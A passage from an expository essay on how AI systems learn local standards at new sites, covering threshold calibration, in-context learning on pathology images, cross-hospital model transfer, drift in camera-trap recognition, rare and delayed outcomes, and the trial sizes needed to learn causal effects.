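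If labelled cells arrive at random instead, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off matters. With n random cells, these two each lie about 1/n from the cut-off on average, so a precision of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 cells. With exactly 100, a guess halfway between the two is within 0.01 of the true cut-off about 86 per cent of the time. Raising this to 95 per cent takes 150 cells.

The third way is for someone at B to say "we count everything above 0.6", which takes one sentence.

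If each answer takes ten seconds, the biologist can give seven in just over a minute and a hundred in 17 minutes, while labelling 5,000 cells for a conventional classifier would take her 14 hours. With a good prior, she needs even fewer answers. Two are enough if nearly all laboratories use one of four published cut-offs.

*Inflammation and macrophage polarization are associated with Modic change type* (2025), a study of slipped discs, did something like this for real macrophages. The researchers evaluated 50 pictures by hand for each antibody stain, matched an automatic counter in ImageJ, an image-analysis program, to the average of two observers, and then ran it on all their images. So local tuning can be worth the trouble even for this task, at least when there are many images to count. But their test was a correlation above 0.8, which is a poor check on a cut-off because a counter that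 always found twice as many cells as the observers would still correlate perfectly with them.

The calculation assumes the score captures everything the staff consider. If they also look at the cell's shape and its neighbours, the system has to learn several numbers instead of one. The calculation also assumes the answers are consistent. In the halving method, one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong part of the range and wastes every later question. If a quarter of answers are wrong, all seven are right only 13 per cent of the time. Each answer then carries 0.19 bits, as in the hospital example, so even the best method needs at least 35 answers.

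### Learning from a few pathology images

Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024) provided the first good evidence that a general model could learn such tasks from its input, in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*. They gave GPT-4V, a long-outdated OpenAI model, up to ten labelled pictures of each class and then a new picture to classify. For two of the tasks, they compared examples drawn at random with examples that resembled the new picture.

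| Task and choice of examples | None | 3 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tumour or normal, random | 62% | 67% | 78% | 90% |
| Type of colon polyp, random | 57% | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Type of colon polyp, similar | 57% | 66% | 72% | 83% |
| Cancer in lymph node, random | 60% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Cancer in lymph node, similar | 60% | 75% | 82% | 88% |

With ten similar examples per class, GPT-4V beat small image classifiers trained on the same few pictures. But Ferber and colleagues found those examples by searching a larger labelled collection for each new picture, using a network trained on pathology images. A laboratory with only twenty labelled pictures has no such collection, so the rows with random examples better indicate what it could expect.

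GPT-4V used the examples partly to adjust how readily it called an image cancerous. Without examples, it recognised every cancerous lymph-node image but called 80 per cent of the healthy ones cancerous. With ten similar examples per class, it got 80 per cent of the healthy ones right.

Newer models still make many mistakes without examples. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 58 images of breast tissue. Given only the image, their average accuracy was 69.4 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for always answering "benign". Ferber and colleagues used different images, so the two results can't be compared to measure progress. The laboratories have since released stronger models.

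Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from February 2025, 30 labelled images of each class of breast tissue. The model described each image, made a diagnosis, compared its mistakes with the labels and revised its own written diagnostic criteria. This took about six rounds and did not change the model's weights. The researchers also tried giving it clinical definitions written by people.

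| Task | Simple instruction | Definitions written by people | Criteria the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or invasive cancer | 71.9% | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Cancer confined to the ducts or invasive | 82.5% | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| All three classes | 60.3% | 60.5% | 77.8% |

The middle column shows that stating a rule in one sentence is not always enough. The definitions helped a lot in the first task, made no difference with three classes and slightly worsened results in the second task. A definition can specify cells that have broken out of a duct, but the model still has to recognise them. A sentence is enough when the model already measures the right quantity and lacks only the cut-off.

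A laboratory's pathologists can read and correct the written criteria. When three pathologists did so, their ratings of the model's descriptions rose by nearly 20 per cent. The criteria also partly carry over to other models. Those that GPT-4o wrote raised Gemini's accuracy in the first task to 86.8 per cent, but an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers improved only from 55.5 to 67 per cent.

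Learning from corrections in words is close to what Patel asked for, and labelling 60 images takes far less work than building a training pipeline. But Ferber, Hong and their colleagues all used public collections with standard diagnoses, which test whether a model can learn to see what pathologists generally see. They did not give a model two laboratories' conflicting answers for the same slides, so the evidence that models can learn a local standard from examples is still indirect.

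### Shared models at new hospitals

Intensive care data can be used to test models on real differences between sites. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the event than to a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so the choice of cut-off doesn't affect it.

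*AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to adapt a model of bedside-monitor signals with very few local patients. The system tries many combinations of a pretrained model and a way of updating it, from leaving the weights alone to retraining them all. It tests each combination on local patients held back from the fitting, then blends the best ones. If the evidence is too weak, it keeps a default chosen in advance. The researchers found that picking the highest-scoring combination could be worse than always keeping the default, because with so few patients the ranking is largely luck.

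At a new intensive care unit, the system had 64 labelled patients for each task, half of whom had the event. Its average AUROC on six main tasks was 0.701, compared with 0.656 for the best rival method and 0.548 for a model with fixed features and a new final layer. That is a real gain from 64 patients, but when comparing a patient who had the event with one who didn't, the system still gives the wrong one the higher risk about three times in ten.

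On a second set of records, MIMIC-IV, the system scored 0.877 with only one to six positive patients per task, while the best competing system scored 0.585. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Wang and colleagues used both sets of records while developing the method, so their design choices may suit those records. The source model was also trained on MIMIC-III, which comes from the same Boston hospital and overlaps with MIMIC-IV in time. The result from the other intensive care unit is more informative about new sites.

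Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, compared two predictions that depend on the site to different degrees. They trained one network to predict death in intensive care and another to predict discharge within 48 hours, both on records from Boston, then tested them on records from Amsterdam, Bern and a large group of American hospitals.

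| AUROC | American group | Bern | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Boston model unchanged | 0.834 | 0.868 | 0.489 |
| Death, Boston model retrained locally | 0.955 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Discharge, Boston model unchanged | 0.552 | 0.570 | 0.651 |
| Discharge, new model trained locally | 0.716 | 0.759 | 0.823 |

The figures for death look better than they would earlier in a stay, because they cover the last 48 hours, when a dying patient and one about to leave are easiest to tell apart. Still, the same relation between a failing body and death seems to hold in all these places, and the collapse in Amsterdam came from differences in patients and measurement. Retraining on roughly 6,600 local stays fixed it. The retrained models also rescaled every measurement to local values, which requires no labels, while the unchanged model kept Boston's scale. Pardo and colleagues did not test rescaling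 alone, which might have recovered part of the loss without any labelled patients.

Discharge is closer to a local standard. Two patients with identical charts may have different right answers if only one of their hospitals has a free bed on a less intensive ward. Pardo and colleagues give this as the reason to train the discharge model locally, but their results support it only loosely. Even in Boston, the unchanged model scored just 0.716, and once they accounted for repeated measurements of the same patients, training from scratch was not consistently better than starting from the Boston model.

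Where the right answer is the same everywhere, a hospital may gain more from other hospitals' data than from its own. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 43,926 operations at 23 American hospitals to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. Doctors diagnose this injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A model trained on the pooled records scored 0.856 on later patients, compared with 0.770 for models that each hospital trained alone, and no hospital did best with its own model. The pooled model scored 0.882 at four hospitals that had contributed no data. About half of the full network's benefit came from the first four contributing hospitals.

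Images show a similar pattern. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* (2025), models measured the angle of the lower spine. For two hospitals with few images, average errors fell from 11 and 16 degrees with their own models to 5 and 7 degrees with a model that several hospitals trained together.

These results suggest that a model need not learn each hospital from scratch. But Cao and colleagues did not check whether the pooled model's probabilities were accurate at each hospital separately, and a model can rank patients well even when its cut-off is in the wrong place. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) found that models from one hospital performed comparably at others but needed careful recalibration before use.

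### Resetting the cut-off

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 sites in London, alongside the usual human readers. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on older British records. But the developers had set its cut-off using images from 2016, and in 2023 it would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women at the two screening services, where the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent.

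After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. They didn't have to wait to learn who had cancer, because a recall rate depends only on the system's own decisions. At the first service, the system had processed 1,358 women by then, enough to measure a recall rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.2 percentage points. So unlabelled cases are enough to set a cut-off once someone has stated the standard as a rate, such as "recall one woman in twenty". But the rate is only a stand-in for the real goal, and using the same rate at a site where cancer is more common would miss more cancers.

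The right cut-off can even differ between machines in one programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues applied a commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026). The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the cut-off with the best balance of errors was 37 on a Siemens device, 30 on a GE device and 16 on a Philips device. With a single cut-off of 23, the system flagged 18.6 per cent of women. Separate cut-offs reduced this to 12.7 per cent, and the system found two more of the cancers that radiologists had detected.

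The images differed between these machines, which changed the system's scores, but the definition of cancer stayed the same. A new cut-off is therefore not in itself a sign of a new local standard. On the Philips device, the system missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found, and it still missed eight with a cut-off specific to that device. Changing the cut-off can't separate cases that the score no longer distinguishes. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the cut-offs on the same images, with only 35 cancers from the Philips device, so 16 is a rough estimate.

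In other cases the cut-off is a choice. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) applied two cut-offs to the same mammograms. At the developer's recommended score of 10, the system found cancer in 282 of 318 affected breasts. At 4.5, where it raised as many false alarms as human readers, it found 293. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably prefer the higher cut-off, and a better-staffed one the lower. The system can't work out from an image which kind of programme is using it, but a manager can provide that information.

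### When the experts disagree

For many judgements, a site has several standards, one per expert, though everything so far treats it as having one. Before giving some lung-cancer patients immunotherapy, doctors want to know what share of the tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, and the usual cut-offs are 1 and 50 per cent. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists put only 124 of 199 samples, or 62 per cent, in the same category. Any two of them agreed 75 per cent of the time. They all used the same written cut-offs, but their estimates of the share differed by an average of 8 percentage points.

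Pathologists agree more about what is on the slide than about how to sort a matter of degree into categories. In *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* (2024), they agreed 91.7 per cent of the time about whether particular tissue features were present.

An AI that copied one of the three PD-L1 pathologists perfectly would therefore appear to be wrong a quarter of the time when another one checked it. More examples from all three would not help it to satisfy each of them, since they want different answers for the same slide. It could learn the majority view instead. The figures imply that nearly all the disagreements were two against one, so a system that always gave the majority's answer would agree with any one of the pathologists about 87 per cent of the time, which is better than they agree with each other. (This is slightly generous, because each pathologist's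 own vote helps to form the majority.)

Existing software does not reliably reach that level. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (2025) compared two automatic systems with the median of six pathologists, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the pathologists was 0.66. One system's agreement with their median was 0.55, and the other's was 0.16.

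Patel's objection is weakest for the example he chose. Whether a dot is a macrophage has a definite answer, and the way a laboratory prepares its slides changes mainly the inputs. A few dozen labelled images can now replace much of the pipeline. Adjusting to a different cut-off takes a minute of the biologist's time. Giving seven answers for each of a hundred such tasks would take her about two hours.

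It is stronger where the answers are noisy. If a quarter of them are wrong, the same hundred tasks would take her nearly ten hours at the least, and for some of them she and her colleagues would first have to agree on what they want. A new employee faces that problem too, and usually copies a nearby colleague. Patel is also right that reliability matters. The system that learned from 64 patients beat its rivals, but no hospital would act on an AUROC of 0.7 without a doctor checking each case.

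His strongest point, which the calculation leaves out, is that seven questions are enough only if the system has some reason to ask about the cut-off. Laboratory B's slides look exactly like laboratory A's, so they give a system that arrives from A no sign that anything is different. It would keep counting cells above 0.4 until somebody at B looked at its results and objected.

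## Rare events, late results and sites that keep changing

The biologist can teach a system her cut-off in about a minute because the cells are already on her slides. A hospital cannot show a system what happens on its wards in a power cut until the power fails. Even a system that needs only one example has to wait for it, and how long depends on the site.

Suppose an event happens at random, r times a year on average. The chance that it has happened at least once within t years is

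1 − e^(−rt)

For an event that happens once a year on average, this gives an 8 per cent chance of seeing at least one within 30 days, 63 per cent within a year and 95 per cent within three years. A learner that needs more than one example has to wait longer.

| Examples needed | Years until there is a 95% chance of having seen them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 15.7 |

A learner that needs one example instead of ten is ready almost 13 years sooner. Only a prior that could handle the event without any example would shorten the wait further. Scheduled events are easier, since a harvest or an annual audit will come within twelve months.

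A site can also have many kinds of rare event. If a factory has 100 kinds of breakdown and each happens once every ten years on average, it has about ten breakdowns a year. After one year, about 90 per cent of new breakdowns would still be of a kind the system had never encountered there, and after ten years about 37 per cent would be. The system could still be useful from its first week, because staff could handle ten breakdowns a year themselves. But if one of the breakdowns could kill somebody, the owner might refuse to rely on the system at all, especially since proving it safe takes many trials without an error.

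Ecologists have measured such waits with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. For *How long is enough to detect terrestrial animals?* (2014), Si, Kays and Ding ran 19 of them for two years in 24 hectares of forest in eastern China with ten resident species of ground-living birds and mammals. Finding nine of the ten took 931 camera-days, and finding all ten took about 8,700. The rarest, the small-toothed ferret-badger, appeared seven times in 13,824 camera-days. At that rate, a single camera would need 16 years for a 95 per cent chance of photographing one.

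### Results that arrive late

Outcomes can take months or years to appear, even when cases come quickly. A farmer who tries a new seed learns the yield at harvest, and an engineer who changes a lubricant learns months later how much the bearings have worn. If a hospital treats 200 patients a year and tracks five-year survival, a system installed today will have data on 1,000 new patients after five years, but no complete survival results for any year's cohort. A year later it will have them for the first 200.

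Early signs can shorten the wait for a result. Metal particles in the oil suggest wear before a bearing fails, and a scan may show after two months whether a tumour is shrinking. The system can learn from other sites how well such signs predict the final result, but it has to assume the relationship holds at this site too.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what delay costs a learner that makes one decision after another. They measured regret, the learner's total loss compared with always making the best single choice. In *stochastic* problems, where each option's results vary at random around a fixed average, delay adds to the regret. In *adversarial* problems, where the results may change in any way at all, delay multiplies it. *Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking* (2024) applies their method to ranking n items for users and gives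 these limits:

stochastic: R(T) ≤ R₀(T) + nτ

adversarial: R(T) ≤ (τ + 1) × R₀(T / (τ + 1))

R₀ is the regret without delay, T is the number of decisions, and τ is the longest delay, counted in decisions. For the many learning methods whose regret grows with the square root of T, a delay of 99 decisions makes the adversarial limit ten times as high, however long the learner continues. The stochastic penalty is a fixed amount, so it matters less as decisions accumulate.

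Delayed results do more harm when conditions change. Suppose a factory changes its lubricant every year and bearing wear takes six months to show. For the first six months after each change, the system has no results for the current lubricant. If the factory changed lubricant every four months, every result would be for one no longer in use, and even a perfect learner would always be out of date.

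### Drift

*Drift* is change at a site over time that makes earlier observations less useful. It can be abrupt, as when a factory gets a new customer, or gradual, as when a camera lens gets dirty. Some changes reverse, as the seasons do. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) cites models for predicting deaths in intensive care that failed to adapt to Covid-19 patients. It also mentions fraud detection, where the model itself causes some of the drift because criminals change their methods to get past it.

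Drift limits how accurate a learner can become. When the factory oven's offset was fixed and each reading had a noise of 1 degree, 99 readings were enough to measure the offset to within 0.1 degrees. Now suppose the offset also wanders at random, typically by q degrees between readings. If s is the noise in one reading and q is much smaller than s, the typical error of the best possible estimate settles at about

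√(qs)

With q = 0.1 and s = 1, the error never falls below about 0.3 degrees, because old readings lose their value as fast as new ones arrive. To reach 0.1 degrees, the factory would have to read the thermometer a hundred times as often, so that the offset changed less between readings. That is easy with a thermometer, but a farm can't measure its harvest a hundred times as often.

### 546 cameras over time

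The most detailed test of learning at changing sites is StreamTrap, which Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. It covers 546 fixed wildlife cameras, each with more than 1,000 pictures spread over at least six months. The researchers split each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days. After each period, they could train a model on all the labelled pictures so far, then tested it on the next period.

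The researchers used BioCLIP 2, a vision model trained on pictures of living things, and gave it a list of the species known to occur at each camera. They scored it by averaging its accuracy across species, so a species with a hundred pictures counted as much as one with thousands. Without any local training, the model scored above 90 per cent at 161 cameras and between 50 and 80 per cent at 162.

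Jeon and colleagues then chose 20 cameras that covered the range from easy to hard.

| Training at the camera | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning on all past pictures | 53.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on all past pictures | 82.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on pictures from every period, including later ones | 90.4% |

Plain fine-tuning made the model worse at all 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66 to 11 per cent.

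Jeon and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the examples are few and unbalanced, because a camera can only record the animals that pass it. On average, the two most common species at a camera account for 71 per cent of its pictures, or about 4,500, while the two rarest account for about 49. A model trained on such a record learns to guess the common species. The second cause is drift. Leaves fall, the light changes and animals migrate, so next month's pictures have different backgrounds and a different mix of species.

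To test whether drift alone explained the damage, the researchers trained models on pictures from all periods together. Plain fine-tuning still did worse than no local training at 214 of the 546 cameras, so the shortage and imbalance of examples must also do harm.

The improved method combines a small LoRA update with a correction for imbalance. During training, it calculates the probability of species y as

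n_y × exp(score_y) / Σ n_c × exp(score_c)

where n_c is the number of training pictures of species c. The counts already account for deer being common, so the model does not have to build that fact into its scores. In use, the researchers leave the counts out, and a doubtful picture no longer leans towards deer. In a separate test on 20 cameras, neither change helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy from 85.9 to 90.3 per cent.

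All of the average gain from the improved method came from cameras where the general model had been weak. The average score for the ten cameras that started lowest rose from 65.8 to 78.5 per cent, while the average for the ten that started highest stayed at 85.9 per cent. Local training is therefore most worthwhile where the general model is weak, but the owner of a new camera cannot easily tell whether the model is weak there. The model's confidence was only a rough guide to its accuracy.

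Jeon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between 82.2 and 90.4 per cent mainly to drift. But some of it must come from waiting for more data, because the model trained on every period also had more pictures to learn from.

A short record can even mislead a model. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, the researchers stopped the training early and tested the model on later periods. It scored 76.2 per cent with no local training, 73.1 after the first quarter of the periods, 77.8 after half and 82.7 after three quarters. The tests covered different periods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but training on only one season could well make a model less accurate in the next season than no local training at all.

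Earlier versions of a model can become useful again. At 50 other cameras, the researchers kept every earlier version and picked whichever did best in each new period. This raised accuracy from 79.8 to 86.1 per cent, close to the 87.0 per cent of a model trained on every period. Nobody could choose versions this way in the field, because it requires the correct answers for the new period. But the result suggests that last winter's model is worth keeping at a site with seasons.

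The local species list, which a ranger could supply on the first day, raised the model's score more than training on months of pictures did. At ten cameras, the untrained model scored 37.8 per cent when it had to choose among all 1,096 species and other categories in the collection. Training on each camera's past pictures raised this to 76.7 per cent, while giving the untrained model the local list raised it to 82.5 per cent.

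Local training barely helped when the test included species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. The model scored 73.1 per cent without it and 73.4 per cent with it. The version trained on every period scored 66.8 per cent, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the common species.

### Does learning from context avoid the problem?

StreamTrap tests weight updates in a vision model. A system that learns in context keeps its original weights, so it could not suffer the same lasting damage, but unbalanced examples might still mislead it.

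In-context learning works on camera-trap pictures. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Jiang, Irvin and colleagues gave two models, both now long outdated, labelled pictures of nine kinds of animal. GPT-4o improved from 29 to 59 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 60 to 67 per cent. But the researchers drew equal numbers of each species at random from a finished collection. No camera supplies such a balanced set in its first month, so the experiment leaves out the wait for rare animals.

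More recent models need less help. *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on pictures from 30 cameras in the Serengeti, Nkhotakota in Malawi, and New Hampshire. GPT-5 named 85 to 87 per cent of the animals correctly when given the location, the time and a list of likely species, but no example pictures from the camera. For species outside the ten most common in each region, the figure was 57 to 65 per cent. These scores count every picture equally, so they can't be compared with StreamTrap's.

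The best evidence about in-context learning under drift comes from tabular data. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same general kind as the table model that controlled a robot arm. Rows arrived in order, and each model had to predict a row's label before the label was revealed. The in-context models adapted only through the labelled rows in their context, which in the simplest version were always the most recent ones.

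The best in-context model averaged 86.9 per cent accuracy over nine data streams, compared with 81.0 per cent for the best conventional method, which updates itself as data arrive. The in-context models were close to their full accuracy almost from the start, and they recovered fastest after an abrupt change. When labels arrived late, they lost about as much accuracy as the strongest conventional methods, but they stayed ahead because they had been more accurate before the delay.

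One of the streams resembles the output of a wildlife camera. It consists of colour measurements from webcam pictures of ten buildings beside the Rialto Bridge in Venice, taken over several weeks of changing light. *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.0 per cent on this stream for an in-context method and 72.5 per cent for the best conventional one. So a model can follow a change in lighting through its context alone. But the buildings are always there, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles animals that appear rarely, such as ferret-badgers.

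Lee and colleagues chose which rows to keep by combining recent ones with older ones that had been hard to predict, then removing near-duplicates. Verma and colleagues found that keeping the latest rows usually worked just as well. The exception was a stream of electricity-meter readings with long label delays, where keeping selected older rows helped. On the same stream, when labels arrived immediately, updating the context every 1,000 rows instead of after each row cut accuracy from 90.6 to 71.0 per cent. In-context learning adapts quickly to drift only if somebody keeps supplying current, labelled examples.

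Training can also prepare a model for drift. Rød and colleagues found that small transformers keep applying an old rule if the rule never changed during their training. Helli and colleagues trained a table model on millions of artificial datasets whose underlying causes shifted over time, and included the time each row was recorded as an input. On 18 test datasets, its accuracy was 74.4 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the strongest alternatives. In a later comparison by Verma and colleagues, it averaged 83.8 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for a model of the same size and design without this preparation.

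### Records from before the system arrived

Most sites have been collecting observations for years. A hospital's records from the past decade almost certainly include an event that happens once a year, and have a 63 per cent chance of including one that happens once in ten years. The system can read about any of these events that were recorded on its first day. Records also solve much of the problem of late results, since the hospital already has five-year survival results for patients it treated six years ago.

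Drift limits how far back the records are useful. If the hospital changed so much five years ago that older records no longer apply, the chance of finding a usable example of the once-in-ten-years event falls to 39 per cent. Staff may also have recorded only that the power failed, not which pumps stopped. The records also show what followed the choices staff made, but may not show what caused it.

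### Simulated examples

Rastikerdar and colleagues use simulation to turn one appearance of an animal into hundreds of training pictures. Their system, Scout, runs a small model on the camera and sends only unfamiliar pictures to GPT-5. When GPT-5 identifies a new species, Scout downloads public photographs of it, cuts out the animals and pastes them onto empty pictures from that camera, matched by time of day. It then retrains the small model. In one case, the camera recognised the new species when it reappeared six hours later.

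Starting with only a location and 250 empty pictures, Scout reached 76 to 82 per cent accuracy in the three regions. *WildFit* (2024), an earlier system, uses the same kind of composite picture to counter drift. It monitors changes in the background and in the mix of species, checks whether they have reduced accuracy, and if so retrains the model with current backgrounds.

The method works because a badger looks much the same everywhere, while the background is local and easy to photograph. It can teach the model to recognize a species before it first appears at a site, provided somebody expects it. An unexpected species still has to appear and look unfamiliar enough for the camera to flag it. In New Hampshire, the species that Scout discovered appeared 20 times on average, compared with three for those it missed. Simulation therefore helps most with events that people can already describe,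 such as a power cut, and least with faults that nobody has anticipated.

### Pooling across sites

Sites can also share their observations. If k sites can each experience an event r times a year, and the events are independent, the chance that at least one site has seen it by time t is

1 − e^(−krt)

The table shows how long it takes to reach 95 per cent for an event that happens once a year at each site.

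| Sites sharing records | Event that works the same way everywhere | Event that matters only at your site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 11 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Under 3 hours | 3 years |

Pooling records across sites shortens the wait only for evidence about what the sites have in common. Records from ten thousand hospitals can quickly show how a model of infusion pump behaves when the power fails, but not which sockets the generator supplies at another hospital.

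Wildlife surveys also take less time with more cameras. *Monitoring Rarity* describes a search for the Saharan cheetah in which 40 camera stations needed 23 days for a 95 per cent chance of detecting one, while 16 stations needed about two months. In the Chinese forest, three cameras took about 350 days to find eight of the ten species, and 19 cameras found nine in about 80 days.

Pooling pictures from many sites can greatly shorten the wait for enough training examples of a rare animal. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) fine-tuned a French-led group's wildlife model on pictures from many places to distinguish 28 categories of British animal. With about 150 pictures per category, the model was about as accurate on pictures from other sites as with ten times as many, and training took 22 minutes. At the rate that cameras in China photographed ferret-badgers, one camera would need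 about 800 years to record 150 visits, while a thousand would need about ten months.

The British model named 88.8 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent for the newest version of the French-led group's model. But that model has only one category for squirrels, while British conservationists need to separate the protected red from the invasive grey. When Fergus scored both models with the coarser categories, the French-led group's model did slightly better, at 91.4 per cent. The British training had mostly taught distinctions that are useful across a whole region, so the model did not have to learn them separately for each camera.

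Even a model trained on a very large pool of data leaves some differences between sites unlearned. SpeciesNet's developers trained it on more than 65 million camera-trap pictures. In a test by Rastikerdar and colleagues, it scored 93.7 per cent at Serengeti cameras, whose collection was in its training data, but 69.2 per cent at Nkhotakota, whose collection was not. It had a category for every species in the Nkhotakota test. In-context models for tables have a similar weakness. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison on 142 datasets, they did well at predicting later cases from earlier ones when they had up to 100,000 rows. They did worse than conventional methods when the test cases came from groups absent from the data, such as a new hospital.

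Pooling also does little to speed up slow results. A thousand hospitals that start a new treatment today will have about a thousand times as many patients as one would alone, but they will all wait five years for the first five-year survival figures. Pooling can help with harvests, because farms in the southern hemisphere harvest about six months after those in the north. When something new arrives everywhere at almost the same time, as Covid-19 did, no site has old records of it, and the places it reaches first can give the others only a few weeks' warning.

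For many rare events, a system has little to learn that is specific to the site. Once it knows from other hospitals how pumps, lifts and monitors behave in a power cut, it mainly needs to know which of them the local generator keeps running. The wiring plan may show this, and if the plan is out of date, the hospital can find out at its next generator test.

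## Differences that show only when the system acts

Some facts about a site stay hidden until somebody changes something, and a system cannot find them by watching, however fast it learns. For example, every socket works on an ordinary day, so somebody has to cut the mains supply to find out which ones the backup generator feeds.

Suppose a factory moulds parts from plastic pellets that sometimes arrive damp. For years the operators have lowered the machine's temperature by 20 degrees whenever the pellets were damp, and at no other time. An AI system reads all the logs and finds this:

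| | Normal temperature | Lower temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Dry pellets | 2% defective | No records |
| Damp pellets | No records | 8% defective |

The manager asks whether lowering the temperature helps. Let b be the change in the defect rate from the lower temperature and c the change from damp, and assume the two add. The logs determine only their sum, b + c = 6 percentage points. Damp might add six points while the lower temperature has no effect, damp might add ten while the lower temperature removes four, or damp might have no effect while the lower temperature adds all six.

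Each explanation predicts exactly these logs, so another million parts would measure the sum more precisely and still not separate b from c.

A good prior can favour one explanation. Some plastics break down if they are damp when melted, and heat makes this worse, so a system with knowledge of chemistry would guess that the operators are right, though it would still be guessing about this particular machine and plastic.

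Exceptions in the logs would help too. If half the batches are damp and the operators break their rule at random in one batch out of a hundred, the correlation ρ between damp and low temperature is 0.98. Measuring b then takes 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 25, times as many records as in a factory that sets the temperature without regard to damp. But if all the exceptions come from one new operator on the night shift, who also cleans the machine less often, the logs mix the effect of cleaning with that of temperature.

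The reliable solution is to run some damp batches at the normal temperature, choosing them by a coin toss so that nobody can pick the easy ones. The defect rate in those batches should be 8 per cent if temperature has no effect, 12 per cent if the operators are right and 2 per cent if their habit is causing defects.

### What a trial costs

Chance makes the results of such an experiment vary, so one part at each temperature isn't enough. To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of trials of each is

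n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | About 30 |
| 92% and 98% | About 200 |
| 88% and 92% | About 880 |
| 90% and 92% | About 3,200 |

The two middle rows apply to the damp pellets. It takes about 200 parts at each temperature to show that the habit causes the defects, and about 880 to show that it prevents some.

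The time needed to run 3,200 trials of each setting depends on the site. A machine that makes a part every 30 seconds can finish all 6,400 in a little over two days, while a clinic that treats one suitable patient a day would need more than 17 years. A system at a small site may therefore never detect a difference as small as that between 90 and 92 per cent, however capable it is.

Measuring a dimension of each part, instead of recording only pass or fail, can reduce the number of parts needed. Suppose a part fails when that dimension is too far off in one direction, and the setting shifts the dimension's average without changing its spread. If the dimension follows a bell curve, the system needs about 1,000 parts at each setting to tell a 90 per cent pass rate from 92 per cent.

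A system can also learn while it works, moving towards whichever setting seems better. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how well any such method can do. Let p* be the success rate of the best setting, pᵢ that of each worse one, and R(T) the learner's expected regret over T trials, counted in lost successes. For large T,

R(T) ≥ approximately ln T × Σ (p* − pᵢ) / KL(pᵢ, p*)

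where the sum covers the worse settings and

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL divergence measures how much evidence, on average, one trial of the worse setting gives that it is not the best. When the two rates are close, each trial gives very little evidence, so the learner needs many more trials.

If two settings work 90 and 92 per cent of the time, the formula implies that a good learner making 10,000 parts will make about 3,600 of them at the worse setting and lose about 73 good parts as a result. If the settings work 60 and 90 per cent of the time, it will make only about 30 parts at the worse setting and lose about nine good ones. When the factory will make only 1,000 parts, using the 90 per cent setting instead of the 92 per cent one loses at most 20 good parts, so the difference is hardly worth learning.

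The losses keep growing, though more and more slowly, because the learner has to keep rechecking settings that look worse. A run of bad luck can make the best setting look worse than it is, and a learner that never rechecked would sometimes stay with the wrong setting permanently.

The bound applies to every learner whose losses stay small whichever setting is best. A machine fixed at one setting loses nothing if that setting is best, but it would lose on every part at a factory where another setting is better. Only prior knowledge lets a learner beat the bound without that risk. If the system were told in advance that the best setting works 92 per cent of the time and the others at most 90, it could stop checking once it had strong evidence that it had found the best one, and its total losses would stay below a fixed amount.

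### Control that also probes

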